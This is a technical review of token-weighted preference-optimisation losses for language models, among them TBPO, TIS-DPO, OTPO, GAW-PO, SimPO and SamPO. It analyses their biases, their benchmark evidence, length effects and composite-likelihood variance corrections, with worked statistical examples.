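The theorem states that the policy with the lowest TBPO loss is the best policy for an objective that rewards each token's advantage and charges for moving away from the reference model. It depends on several assumptions:

- The token-level Bradley–Terry model is true for tokens that follow different prefixes.
- The policy can represent any distribution, which Nguyen and colleagues call sufficient capacity.
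- The data cover every possible pair of prefixes.
- The weight $w_t$ is exact, although in practice the method has to estimate it during training.

The coverage assumption is unrealistic. Two responses of a few hundred tokens rarely share more than their first words, so almost every pair of prefixes in a dataset occurs once. The estimates therefore depend on how the network generalises from one prefix to another, which the theorem does not address. The theorem is best understood as a consistency result for data that the token-level model generated.

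Nguyen and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They reply that TBPO does more than copy the label to every token, because each comparison accounts for the preceding text. They acknowledge that splitting a response naively could favour tokens that look good locally but make the whole response worse, and say that the state correction reduces this mismatch. They call the method a "principled subsequence-level surrogate" and do not claim that better local choices are always sufficient.

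The reply is right about the text so far. In the worked example, the five log odds would have given a total of −2.91, but an exact subtraction corrects it. The reply doesn't answer the objection about where the labels come from, since every prefix in a pair is still labeled by the preference between the complete responses. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on how well a small network estimates $w_t$.

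### Benchmark results

Nguyen and colleagues trained two models and measured their average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They also tried TBPO-A with 10% of the preference labels reversed, and a version with $w_t$ fixed at 1, which removes the correction.

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
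| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |
| TBPO without the correction | not reported | 68.37 |
| TBPO-A with 10% of labels reversed | not reported | 67.63 |

TBPO had the best average on both models. Some of the largest gains over DPO were on arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 34.9% to 39.3% on Mistral and from 74.2% to 79.2% on Llama. On 200 held-out prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, two language models acting as judges chose TBPO-A's response over the one in the dataset 96% and 98% of the time, compared with 88% and 86% for DPO. TBPO's responses were also shorter, so the judges were not simply choosing longer responses. Training took 41% longer than with DPO.

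These results are good evidence that TBPO is useful for training models, but they don't show that adding up its token scores ranks responses correctly. The six benchmarks measure whether the model answers questions correctly, and the judges compare newly written text with a reference. Neither evaluation adds up the token scores of two existing responses and compares the totals with people's preferences.

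The version without the correction fixes $w_t$ at 1, which in theory counts early differences again at every later position. Yet on Llama it beat DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO, and its average is halfway between DPO's and TBPO-A's. Either the repeated counting does little harm in real text, or these benchmarks do not detect the harm.

A direct test would need pairs in which the parts favour different responses, such as when one response is better presented but has the weaker calculation. Using labels generated from a known reward, researchers could check whether the summed token scores rank the responses in these pairs correctly, and whether errors remain as the dataset grows.

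## Weights on tokens, segments and length

A few words often decide which response people prefer, and the rest make little difference. Many methods therefore give some tokens or segments more weight than others. For parts with margins $d_t$, the weights $w_t$ can go in either of two places:

$$\text{outside: }\;-\sum_t w_t\log\sigma(d_t),\qquad\text{inside: }\;-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t\,d_t\Big).$$

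A weight outside the logistic function sets how much one comparison counts relative to the others. When every component is correct, such weights change the precision of the estimate but not the value it converges to. A weight inside the logistic function changes the reward that the loss fits.

### Outside weights and the winner

Outside weights are harmless only if they don't depend on who won. Suppose A beats B with probability $p$, and the comparison gets weight $w_1$ when A wins and $w_0$ when B wins. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, the derivative of the weighted log likelihood with respect to the margin is $w_1(1-q)$ when A wins and $-w_0q$ when B wins. At the truth, where $q=p$, its average is

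$$p\,w_1(1-p)-(1-p)\,w_0\,p=p(1-p)(w_1-w_0).$$

This is zero only when $w_1=w_0$. Otherwise the fitted margin converges to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{w_1}{w_0}.$$

This calculation also explains the symmetry condition that Zhao and Xia place on item weights.

Suppose 73 of 100 labellers mildly prefer A and 27 strongly prefer B. If a developer gives strong preferences three times the weight, the fitted odds for A are 73 to 81, so B ranks first. The developer may well want strong preferences to count for more, but the fitted probability is then no longer the share of labellers who prefer A.

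Weighting each pair by the length of its winning response is a less obvious mistake. It adds the logarithm of a response's length to its fitted reward, so a response scores 0.69 higher than an equally good one half as long. Emphasising hard examples can also cause bias. If each comparison is weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, and training treats that weight as a constant, every fitted margin converges to half its true value. This error doesn't change how responses are ranked, and a developer could correct it by doubling the margins.

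Weights based on the prompt, the combined length of the two responses or the size of the gap between their scores avoid this bias, but they can still matter when a component is wrong.

### Inside weights and the Bradley–Terry form

If an inside weight depends only on the response that contains the token, the weighted sum of token scores is a valid reward and the Bradley–Terry form still holds. The labels then determine the weighted sum, but the policy's behaviour depends on the unweighted scores. For example, if one token accounts for a true gap of 1 and has a weight of 2, its score needs to change by only 0.5. In DPO this has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ for that token.

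Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, use weights of this kind. They measure how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in a token's embedding, the vector that represents it. They rescale the results so that the least important token gets 0 and the most important gets 1, and they use the same formula for winning and losing responses. They prove, under an assumption about average margins, that their loss is lower than DPO's. A lower loss is not evidence of a better fit, since doubling every margin also lowers the loss on correctly ranked pairs without improving the ranking.

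Weights that depend on both responses are less safe, even when they ignore the label, because they can make preferences cyclic. Suppose responses X, Y and Z each cover three topics, with scores of (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). If all the weight goes to the first topic when comparing X with Y, to the second when comparing Y with Z, and to the third when comparing Z with X, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The two win probabilities for each pair still add up to 1, but no single reward per response can reproduce all three results.

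Weights that depend on which response won don't give a valid probability even for one pair. Suppose two responses both score 2, and the loss halves the loser's score. The margin is $2-1=1$ whichever response wins, so each has a 0.73 probability of winning, and the two probabilities add up to 1.46 instead of 1.

The excess gives the model a way to lower the loss without learning anything about preferences. If labellers split evenly on a pair, the average DPO loss cannot fall below 0.69. With the losing side halved, it is 0.31 when both scores are 2 and 0.007 when both are 10. Writing $a$ for the winner's score and $b$ for the loser's shows why:

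$$a-\tfrac12 b=\tfrac12(a-b)+\tfrac12 a.$$

Half of the weighted margin is the ordinary comparison, and the other half rewards the model for making the winning response more likely, regardless of the losing response's probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, a language model can't make every response more likely, but it can shift probability towards the responses in the dataset and away from all others.

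### TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate a token's reward by comparing two language models, $\pi^+$, which favours good tokens, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones. The estimate, $h_t$, is the logarithm of the token's probability under $\pi^+$ minus the logarithm of its probability under $\pi^-$. The token's weight inside the logistic function is

$$w_t=k\exp\big(\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}(h_t,\,-0.5,\,1.5)\big),$$

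where the clamp limits the estimate to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. In the experiments $k=1$, and $\mu$ is 1 in winning responses and −1 in losing ones, so the weights depend on the label. A token with the highest possible estimate gets a weight of 4.48 if its response won and 0.22 if it lost, a twentyfold difference. The loss also includes a weighted version of TDPO's KL term.

The argument for these weights starts from an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward after every prefix, with a higher level for winning responses than for losing ones. No token would then need special treatment. Real data are not like this, so Liu and colleagues use importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to calculate averages under another. If $D$ is the real distribution and $D^*=D/w$ the ideal one, then for any function $f$

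$$\mathbb E_D\big[f/w\big]=\sum D\,\frac{f}{w}=\sum D^*f=\mathbb E_{D^*}[f].$$

This identity, which is meant to prove that the method is unbiased, is correct, but it applies to a reinforcement-learning objective that averages token advantages. The final loss instead puts the weights inside $\log\sigma$, and applying this nonlinear function to an unbiased average makes it biased. The derivation of the best policy also assumes that the weight doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses, although that token's reward defines the weight.

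The result also requires exact weights. In practice, two trained models estimate them, the clamp cuts off extreme values, and $k$ is a constant although the theorem makes it depend on the prefix. Even with exact weights, the average would be correct for the ideal dataset but would not necessarily recover the preferences of the people who labelled the real one.

When two labellers disagree about a pair with a margin of zero, their DPO updates cancel. In TIS-DPO, the weights depend on the label, so if the two error terms are equal, the combined update raises the probability of tokens with positive estimated rewards and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones, in both responses. The loss therefore partly trains the policy to imitate the difference between $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. This follows from the formula, though the paper does not describe it this way.

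This kind of imitation may be useful if the two models are good. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of making them: giving one model opposite prompts, fine-tuning separate models on winning and losing responses, and using DPO to train one model on the original labels and another on reversed labels. The next table shows how often LLaMA2-7B gave safe answers to harmful requests after training on a safety dataset, as judged by a classifier.

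| Method | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% |
| TIS-DPO, equal weights | 74.9% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from opposite prompts | 75.9% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from separate fine-tuning | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from DPO and reversed DPO | 96.7% |
| TIS-DPO, random weights | 21% |

GPT-4 preferred the best version's responses to DPO's 79% of the time. The improvement came from the estimated weights, since equal weights did no better than DPO. The random weights are a poor control, however. Liu and colleagues describe them as random numbers between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If that description is literal, about a quarter of them were negative and pushed training in the wrong direction, whereas real TIS-DPO weights are always positive.

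The gains were much smaller outside safety. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of knowledge and reasoning, TIS-DPO beat DPO by less than a point on both models.

### Optimal-transport weights

In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) give more weight to tokens with a close match in the other response. They reason that content shared by two responses to the same question probably answers it, much as the majority answer among several tends to be right.

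Their method, OTPO, measures the distance $M_{ij}$ between the model's internal representations of token $i$ in the winning response and token $j$ in the losing one. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to match the two sets of tokens. The result is a table $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount matched between the two tokens. Its entries minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij}+\epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij}+\epsilon_2\,(\text{two KL terms}).$$

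The second term spreads the matches out, and the KL terms keep the weights close to the equal weights used in DPO. A token's weight is the sum of its row or column in $\Gamma$, rescaled so that the weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter response.

Swapping the labels only swaps the rows and columns, so the weights don't depend on which response was preferred. Because the weights on a response vary with the other response in the pair, the same text can get different scores when it is compared with different responses, and cycles like the one between X, Y and Z are possible.

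Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses. The next table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1% | 51.5% | 2168 |
| Equal weights, same total for both responses | 52.6% | 46.4% | 1796 |
| OTPO | 53.4% | 47.6% | 1791 |
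| Transport weights, original totals | 48.5% | 52.1% | 2167 |

OTPO's length-adjusted win rate was 5.2 points above DPO's, but equalising the totals accounts for 4.5 of those points. Without that step, the transport weights added only 0.4 points. In three other combinations of model and dataset, OTPO beat DPO by 0.5 to 1.7 points. On a summarisation task, it beat the next best method by 8.6 points. However, the test counted summaries over a certain length as losses, which favours methods that produce shorter summaries.

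Two experts also compared answers to 50 questions. They preferred OTPO's answers to the original model's 62% and 64% of the time, and DPO's 46% and 50% of the time. Their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.37.

### GAW-PO

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) designed *GAW-PO* to protect the content that OTPO emphasises. A losing response may contain correct calculations or good formatting, and DPO makes these less likely along with the errors. GAW-PO reduces the penalty on tokens in the losing response that support the same behaviour as winning responses.

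For each losing token, the method computes the gradient $g_t$, which is the change to the model's weights that would make the token more likely. It compares this with $g_{\mathrm{pair}}$, the corresponding direction for the winning response, and $g_{\mathrm{global}}$, the average direction over all winning responses. If $g_t$ points the same way as either, penalising the token would undo something useful. The weight is

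$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right),\qquad s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g_{\mathrm{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t,g_{\mathrm{global}}\rangle\big).$$

Winning tokens keep a weight of 1, so the weights depend on the label. Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting loss no longer follows from DPO's derivation and call it a "contrastive surrogate".

In the GAW-PO examples, the weights depend on context. Formatting marks around a piece of code received a high weight when the prompt asked for no extra text and a low weight when it did not. But the formula limits every weight to between 0.27 and 0.73, and the average was 0.489. GAW-PO therefore roughly halves the losing response's contribution, as in the example where the two probabilities add up to 1.46. As a result, it rewards raising the winning response's probability in its own right.

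Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.34 for TIS-DPO and 41.02 for DPO. It scored higher than DPO on most benchmarks but lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (29.8 against 33.3). But GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

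A second experiment used the same learning rate for DPO and GAW-PO and varied $\beta$. The two methods performed similarly when $\beta$ was large. DPO did best near $\beta=0.02$ and had lost almost all its ability at $\beta=0.002$, where GAW-PO reached its highest average. Dutulescu and colleagues also tested simpler weights at $\beta=0.002$.

| Weights on losing tokens, $\beta=0.002$ | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
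|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

A constant weight prevented most of DPO's collapse, which fits the idea that the extra push towards winning responses stabilises training. Choosing the weights token by token added another 2.1 points on average and 13 points on coding. These controls are much better than TIS-DPO's because they keep the average penalty roughly the same. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

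### The case for biased weights

A loss that converges to the wrong reward can still rank responses better when data are limited. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, and only one token in each matters. The true gap between the responses is 1, and the model's estimate of each token's score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.2. The estimated gap includes the errors from all 200 tokens, so its error has standard deviation 2.8, and the model ranks the pair correctly only 64% of the time.

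If the two important tokens instead get a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1, the average fitted gap is 0.5, which is wrong, but the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.31. The model then ranks the pair correctly 94% of the time. With a hundred times as much data, the unweighted total would almost always rank the pair correctly too, and its fitted gap would be correct.

Weighting is therefore most attractive when labels are scarce and the weights come from a good source. In the example, weights that emphasised two irrelevant tokens would worsen the ranking. OTPO and GAW-PO differ in how they handle content that two responses share, yet both improved on DPO in their own tests. This suggests that benchmark gains are weak evidence that a method has found the tokens people care about.

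### Adding or averaging over tokens

DPO sums token scores, while SimPO averages them, which gives each token in a response of length $|y|$ an inside weight of $1/|y|$. A response with ten tokens scoring 0.3 each has a higher sum than one with four tokens scoring 0.5 each (3 versus 2), but a lower mean (0.3 versus 0.5).

The right ranking depends on what people value. If every token adds useful information, the total is a natural measure. For clarity or tone, an average may fit better, because doubling an essay's length doesn't double its clarity. But an average can fall even when the added text is useful. Adding a token worth 0.3 to the four-token response raises its total to 2.3 but lowers its mean to 0.46.

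Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also remove the reference model. Their reward is the average log probability of a response's tokens, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

Some adjustment for length is hard to avoid without a reference model, because log probabilities are negative and their sum falls with every extra token. DPO's token scores compare two models and can be positive or negative, so a longer response does not automatically score lower.

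The weight $1/|y|$ depends only on the response, so averaging preserves the Bradley–Terry form. The constant $\gamma$, which is at least 0.5 in most of the recommended settings, breaks that form because it always counts against whichever response won. Meng and colleagues compare it to home advantage in sport, but the home team is known before the match. With $\gamma=1$ and equal rewards, each response has a 27% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 54% rather than 100%. If 73% of labellers prefer A, A still ranks first, but the fitted margin is too large, at 1.64 instead of 0.99.

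Removing the length adjustment from SimPO lowered Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%, while DPO scored 15.1%. The correlation between a response's length and its average log probability was 0.82 without the adjustment, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't fully predict how much a model writes, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's.

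A loss can also average token scores within segments. Yun and colleagues follow SimPO and average the scores separately for the reasoning and the answer, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't outweigh a short answer. But their third loss term averages over the whole response, so the longer segment counts for more. If 900 tokens of reasoning average 0.1 and a 100-token answer averages −0.5, the overall average is still positive, at 0.04.

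### Informative cluster size

Statisticians face a similar choice with clustered data, such as patients grouped by hospital or teeth grouped by person. Cluster size is informative when outcomes differ systematically between large and small clusters. Suppose one person has 10 teeth, half of them decayed, and another has 30 teeth, a tenth of them decayed. The decay rate is 20% if every tooth counts equally and 30% if every person does.

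*Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* describes averages for two populations, all members and typical members. A typical member is one picked at random from a randomly chosen cluster. A composite likelihood adds up the scores as if all observations were independent, which estimates the average for all members. Dividing each observation's contribution by its cluster's size estimates the average for typical members, because every cluster then has a total weight of 1, as *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains.

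Either average can be a legitimate target. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of guidelines for trials that assign treatments to whole clusters, treats the weighting of individuals and clusters as part of defining the research question. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* that an estimator designed for one average may be biased for the other.

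In a per-part loss, each pair of responses is a cluster of part comparisons. Suppose labellers compare reasoning steps that state their assumptions with steps that don't. They prefer stated assumptions 80% of the time in two-step solutions, but only 40% of the time in eight-step solutions, where the assumptions become repetitive. If the data contain equal numbers of short and long solutions and the reward model has a single coefficient for stating assumptions, its predicted probability that labellers prefer stated assumptions converges to 48% when every step has equal weight and 60% when every solution does, so the choice of weights reverses the ranking of the two kinds of step.

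A model that took length into account could match both percentages, and the weights would no longer affect what it converges to. Even with equal weights for solutions, cluster size can confound the effect of a feature that is more common in clusters of some sizes than others, as *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* points out. For example, if bullet points mostly appear in long responses, their apparent value may partly be the value of length.

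Dividing by length can also cause bias if the verdicts determine the length. Suppose each step of a solution is correct with probability 80%, and a labeller checks steps in order until reaching the first error. Weighting every checked step equally gives the correct estimate of 80%, but weighting every solution equally gives about 60%. Solutions with an early error have few checked steps, so the error gets a large weight. The weight depends on the outcome, as it does with the outside weights that favour one winner.

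When cluster size is unrelated to the outcome, the choice of weights has less effect on what the estimate converges to. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* notes that other methods, such as mixed-effects models, may then give more precise estimates than methods that treat observations as independent.

### Evidence on length bias

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO favours long responses because it sums scores over tokens. A shift of 0.01 in every token's score changes the total by 3 for a 300-token response but only by 1 for a 100-token response. Their SamPO method randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, then computes the DPO loss from the sampled tokens and the shorter response's tokens.

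On average, SamPO's margin is the shorter length times the difference between the two mean token scores. For the earlier pair, the ten-token response contributes 1.2 after sampling and the four-token response contributes 2, so SamPO's average margin favours the same response as the mean does. The margin's scale varies from pair to pair with the shorter length.

To test for length bias, Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback into two sets of 27,000 pairs, one where the longer response won and one where the shorter response won. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. The model scored 49.7 before this training.

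| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response won | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter response won | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Lu and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse in the second row to the way it adds up token scores, but the selection of pairs could also explain it. Keeping only pairs where the shorter response won applies an extreme outside weight, 1 to those pairs and 0 to the rest. Even a perfect estimator would learn from such data that the shorter response always wins. SamPO's resistance to this selection is useful, but the test doesn't show how large DPO's length bias is on ordinary data.

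In a more direct comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on the full dataset had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 32.0% with SamPO and 23.2% with DPO, and SamPO's responses were 11% shorter. People also judged a 72-billion-parameter model's answers on reading comprehension, logic and role-play. They found 78% acceptable after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either method.

SimPO sometimes overcorrected in these experiments. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its responses averaged 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. In one case it answered only "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to provide some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's responses to the starting model's 79% of the time on this data, but only 33% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts.

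SamPO's advantage also depends on the data and the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, it beat DPO by 4.0 points on length-adjusted win rate with Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, but trailed by 1.0 to 1.9 points in the other three settings. DPO's effect on length varied too. It lengthened Llama-3.2-3B's responses by about 3% on UltraFeedback and shortened them by about 3% on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset.

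## Sandwich variance and loss of precision

Splitting each of 1,000 judgements into 100 parts puts 100,000 terms in the loss but adds no new judgements. The usual standard error formulas treat each term as an independent observation, so a developer who relies on them will think the fitted rewards are far more precise than they are, even when those rewards converge to the right values. Composite likelihood theory corrects the standard errors with two matrices, $H$ and $J$, which also show how much precision a split loses compared with the full likelihood.

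### Curvature and variability

Take one independent unit of data, such as a preference pair, and let $u(\theta)$ be its composite score, the gradient of its log composite likelihood. Then define

$$H=\mathbb E\Big[-\frac{\partial u}{\partial\theta}\Big],\qquad J=\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

$H$ measures how sharply the log likelihood curves near its peak, and $J$ measures how much the score varies from one pair to the next. (This $J$ is unrelated to the averaged loss $J(d)$.) Varin and colleagues call them the sensitivity and variability matrices.

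The estimate $\hat\theta$ from $n$ pairs makes the scores add up to zero. Near the true value each score is almost a straight line with average slope $-H$, so

$$\hat\theta-\theta\approx H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(\theta),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,H^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

The matrix $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$ is called the sandwich variance because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. Its inverse, $G=HJ^{-1}H$, is the Godambe information, named after V. P. Godambe. A larger $G$ therefore means a smaller variance.

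For a correct full likelihood, $H$ and $J$ are equal. The score has mean zero, so $\int u\,f\,dy=0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating gives

$$\int\frac{\partial u}{\partial\theta}\,f\,dy+\int u\,u^{\top}f\,dy=-H+J=0.$$

The sandwich then reduces to $H^{-1}$, which is the variance that standard software reports. The second integral appears only because $u$ is the gradient of $\log f$ for the same $f$ that generates the data. A composite likelihood is not the density of the data, so the argument fails for the whole product. It still holds for each correct component. If every component has weight 1, then

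$$H=\sum_k\mathrm{Var}(u_k),\qquad J=\sum_k\mathrm{Var}(u_k)+\sum_{k\neq l}\mathrm{Cov}(u_k,u_l).$$

The two matrices therefore differ by the covariances between components. When these covariances are positive, $J$ is larger than $H$ and the naive variance $H^{-1}/n$ is too small.

### One label, a hundred copies

When 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, the estimated margin is 0.99. Each label carries information $I=0.73\times0.27=0.197$, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{100\times0.197}=0.23$ and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44.

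Now suppose each response has $T$ identical parts, and a per-part loss copies the annotator's label $v$ to every part and fits one shared margin $\theta$. The score for one annotator is $T(v-\sigma(\theta))$, so

$$H=T\,I,\qquad J=T^2I,\qquad H^{-1}JH^{-1}=\frac{T^2I}{T^2I^2}=\frac1I.$$

The true variance is the same as before, because the copies add no information. The naive formula gives a variance of $1/(TI)$, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt T$. At $T=100$ the naive interval runs from 0.95 to 1.04, which is ten times too narrow. Such an interval contains its target value only about 16% of the time.

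The same problem affects significance tests. A likelihood ratio test compares the best fit with the fit under a hypothesis, such as a margin of zero, and Varin and colleagues note that a composite likelihood changes the distribution of the test statistic. In this example the statistic is 100 times too large. A developer who tests two equally good responses at the 5% level would find a significant difference 84% of the time. AIC, a common criterion for choosing between models, penalises each extra parameter. Its composite version replaces the number of parameters with the trace of $JH^{-1}$, so one coefficient fitted to 100 copies is penalised as 100 parameters.

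If each part has its own margin, the naive standard error of a single margin is correct, since each regression uses every label once. But the standard error of the margins' total is again $\sqrt T$ times the naive figure, because all $T$ estimates come from the same labels and so rise and fall together. The fitted total may also be biased because the labels are copied, and these standard errors do not account for that bias.

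### Adding up scores before squaring them

The remedy is simple to program. Let $u_{ik}$ be the score from component $k$ of pair $i$, evaluated at the fitted parameter. Varin and colleagues give these estimates, written here for equal weights:

$$\hat H=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k u_{ik}u_{ik}^{\top},\qquad \hat J=\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\sum_k u_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_k u_{ik}\Big)^{\top}.$$

To estimate $H$, we square each score and then add the squares, while to estimate $J$, we add the scores within each pair and then square the sum. If an annotator picks the first response, each of the 100 copies has a score of 0.27, so the pair adds $100\times0.27^2=7.3$ to the estimate of $H$ and $(100\times0.27)^2=729$ to the estimate of $J$.

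Separate verdicts on each part also overlap, though less completely. If $T$ verdicts share one margin and every two of them have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\frac JH=1+(T-1)\rho.$$

With 100 steps and a correlation of only 0.1, the ratio is 10.9. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of 3.3, and the 100 verdicts contain as much information as about 9 independent ones.

Dependence can extend beyond a single pair, because the same person usually labels many pairs. Someone who likes long answers will favour them across hundreds of prompts. The scores should then be summed for each annotator before squaring. How much this matters depends on how many judgements each person gives. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and lists the size of its dataset beside those of two earlier ones.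 The last column below shows the ratio $J/H$ if any two scores from one person have a correlation of 0.01 and everyone gives the same number of judgements.

| Dataset | Conversations | Users | Conversations per user | $J/H$ at $\rho=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 338,704 | 143 | 2,369 | 24.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 | 13,500 | 4.9 | 1.04 |
| Chatbot Arena | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 | 1.02 |

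A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one person's labels, but in the Anthropic data it would make naive standard errors too small by a factor of 5. The 338,704 conversations would carry about as much information as 13,700 independent ones, and more labels from the same 143 people would add very little precision.

Grouping also requires many independent groups. The scores sum to zero at the fitted parameter, so if one annotator supplied every label, the estimate of $J$ would be exactly zero even though the rewards would be highly uncertain. When there are few groups compared with the number of parameters, Varin and colleagues recommend resampling methods such as the jackknife, which refits the model once for each group with that group left out. If refitting takes too much computation, one step of a standard optimiser from the full fit can approximate each refit.

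If several annotators judge the same prompts, any two verdicts that share an annotator or a prompt may be correlated. The estimate of $J$ has to include the product of their scores, so grouping by annotator isn't enough.

### All pairs from one ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs gives an intermediate case, where the verdicts overlap but are not copies of each other. The loss of precision can be calculated exactly when a labeller ranks $K$ equally good responses and every order is equally likely. The derivation below uses the Plackett–Luce model.

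Each response appears in $K-1$ pairs. It wins each with probability 1/2, which contributes $1/4$ to the curvature, so its diagonal entry in $H$ is $(K-1)/4$. Its score is the number of responses it beats minus the expected number. The number it beats is equally likely to be $0,1,\dots,K-1$, which has variance $(K^2-1)/12$. Therefore

$$\frac JH=\frac{(K^2-1)/12}{(K-1)/4}=\frac{K+1}{3}.$$

By symmetry, the off-diagonal entries have the same ratio. Dividing $H$ by this ratio gives the Godambe information, whose diagonal entry is $3(K-1)/(4(K+1))$.

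The full likelihood treats the ranking as a series of choices. When $n$ responses remain, a given response is still among them with probability $n/K$, and the labeller picks it with probability $1/n$. The information about its reward is

$$\sum_{n=2}^{K}\frac nK\cdot\frac1n\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)=\frac{K-h_K}{K},\qquad h_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K.$$

The efficiency of the split is the Godambe information as a share of the full information:

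$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-h_K)}.$$

| Responses ranked | Pairs | $J/H$ | Naive standard error too small by a factor of | Independent comparisons with the same information | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 1.83 | 10.8 | 88% |

The efficiency falls to 75% for very long rankings. The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine responses carry about as much information as 11 independent judgements, which is consistent with OpenAI's experience that treating the pairs as separate data points led to overfitting.

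The ratio $J/H$ measures how wrong the naive variance formula is, while the efficiency compares the precision of the split with that of the best possible method. A large ratio therefore need not mean a large loss of precision. With copied labels, the ratio can be 100 even though the estimate is as precise as one that uses each label once. For a ranking of nine items, the ratio is above 3, but splitting the ranking loses only an eighth of the information.

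The efficiency changes little when the responses differ in quality. For example, if responses X, Y and Z have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the true gap between X and Z is $\log4$, or 1.39. With 100 rankings, the all-pairs estimate of this gap has a naive standard error of 0.192 and a sandwich standard error of 0.219, while the full likelihood would give 0.214. The efficiency for this gap is 95.5%, compared with 96.4% for three equal responses.

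In their 2023 work on learning from rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators have approximately normal errors in large samples. The full-likelihood estimator has variance $\mathcal I^{-1}$, the inverse of the usual information. The estimator that splits each ranking into pairs has a sandwich variance, whose middle matrix is computed from the score summed over all pairs in a ranking. They conclude that the full likelihood is more efficient, since no estimator of this kind has lower variance in large samples. Their proof also holds when the responses differ in quality, but it does not quantify the loss of precision from splitting.

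Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four, as the formula above predicts. Their finite-sample bounds instead favor the split, because the bound for the full likelihood has a factor of $K^4$ inside the square root and the bound for the split does not. They think the difference probably comes from a loose analysis of the full likelihood.

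### When extra data reduce precision

*Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* (Xu, Reid and Xu, 2016) shows that adding an independent observation can reduce the information in a composite likelihood, which cannot happen with an ordinary likelihood.

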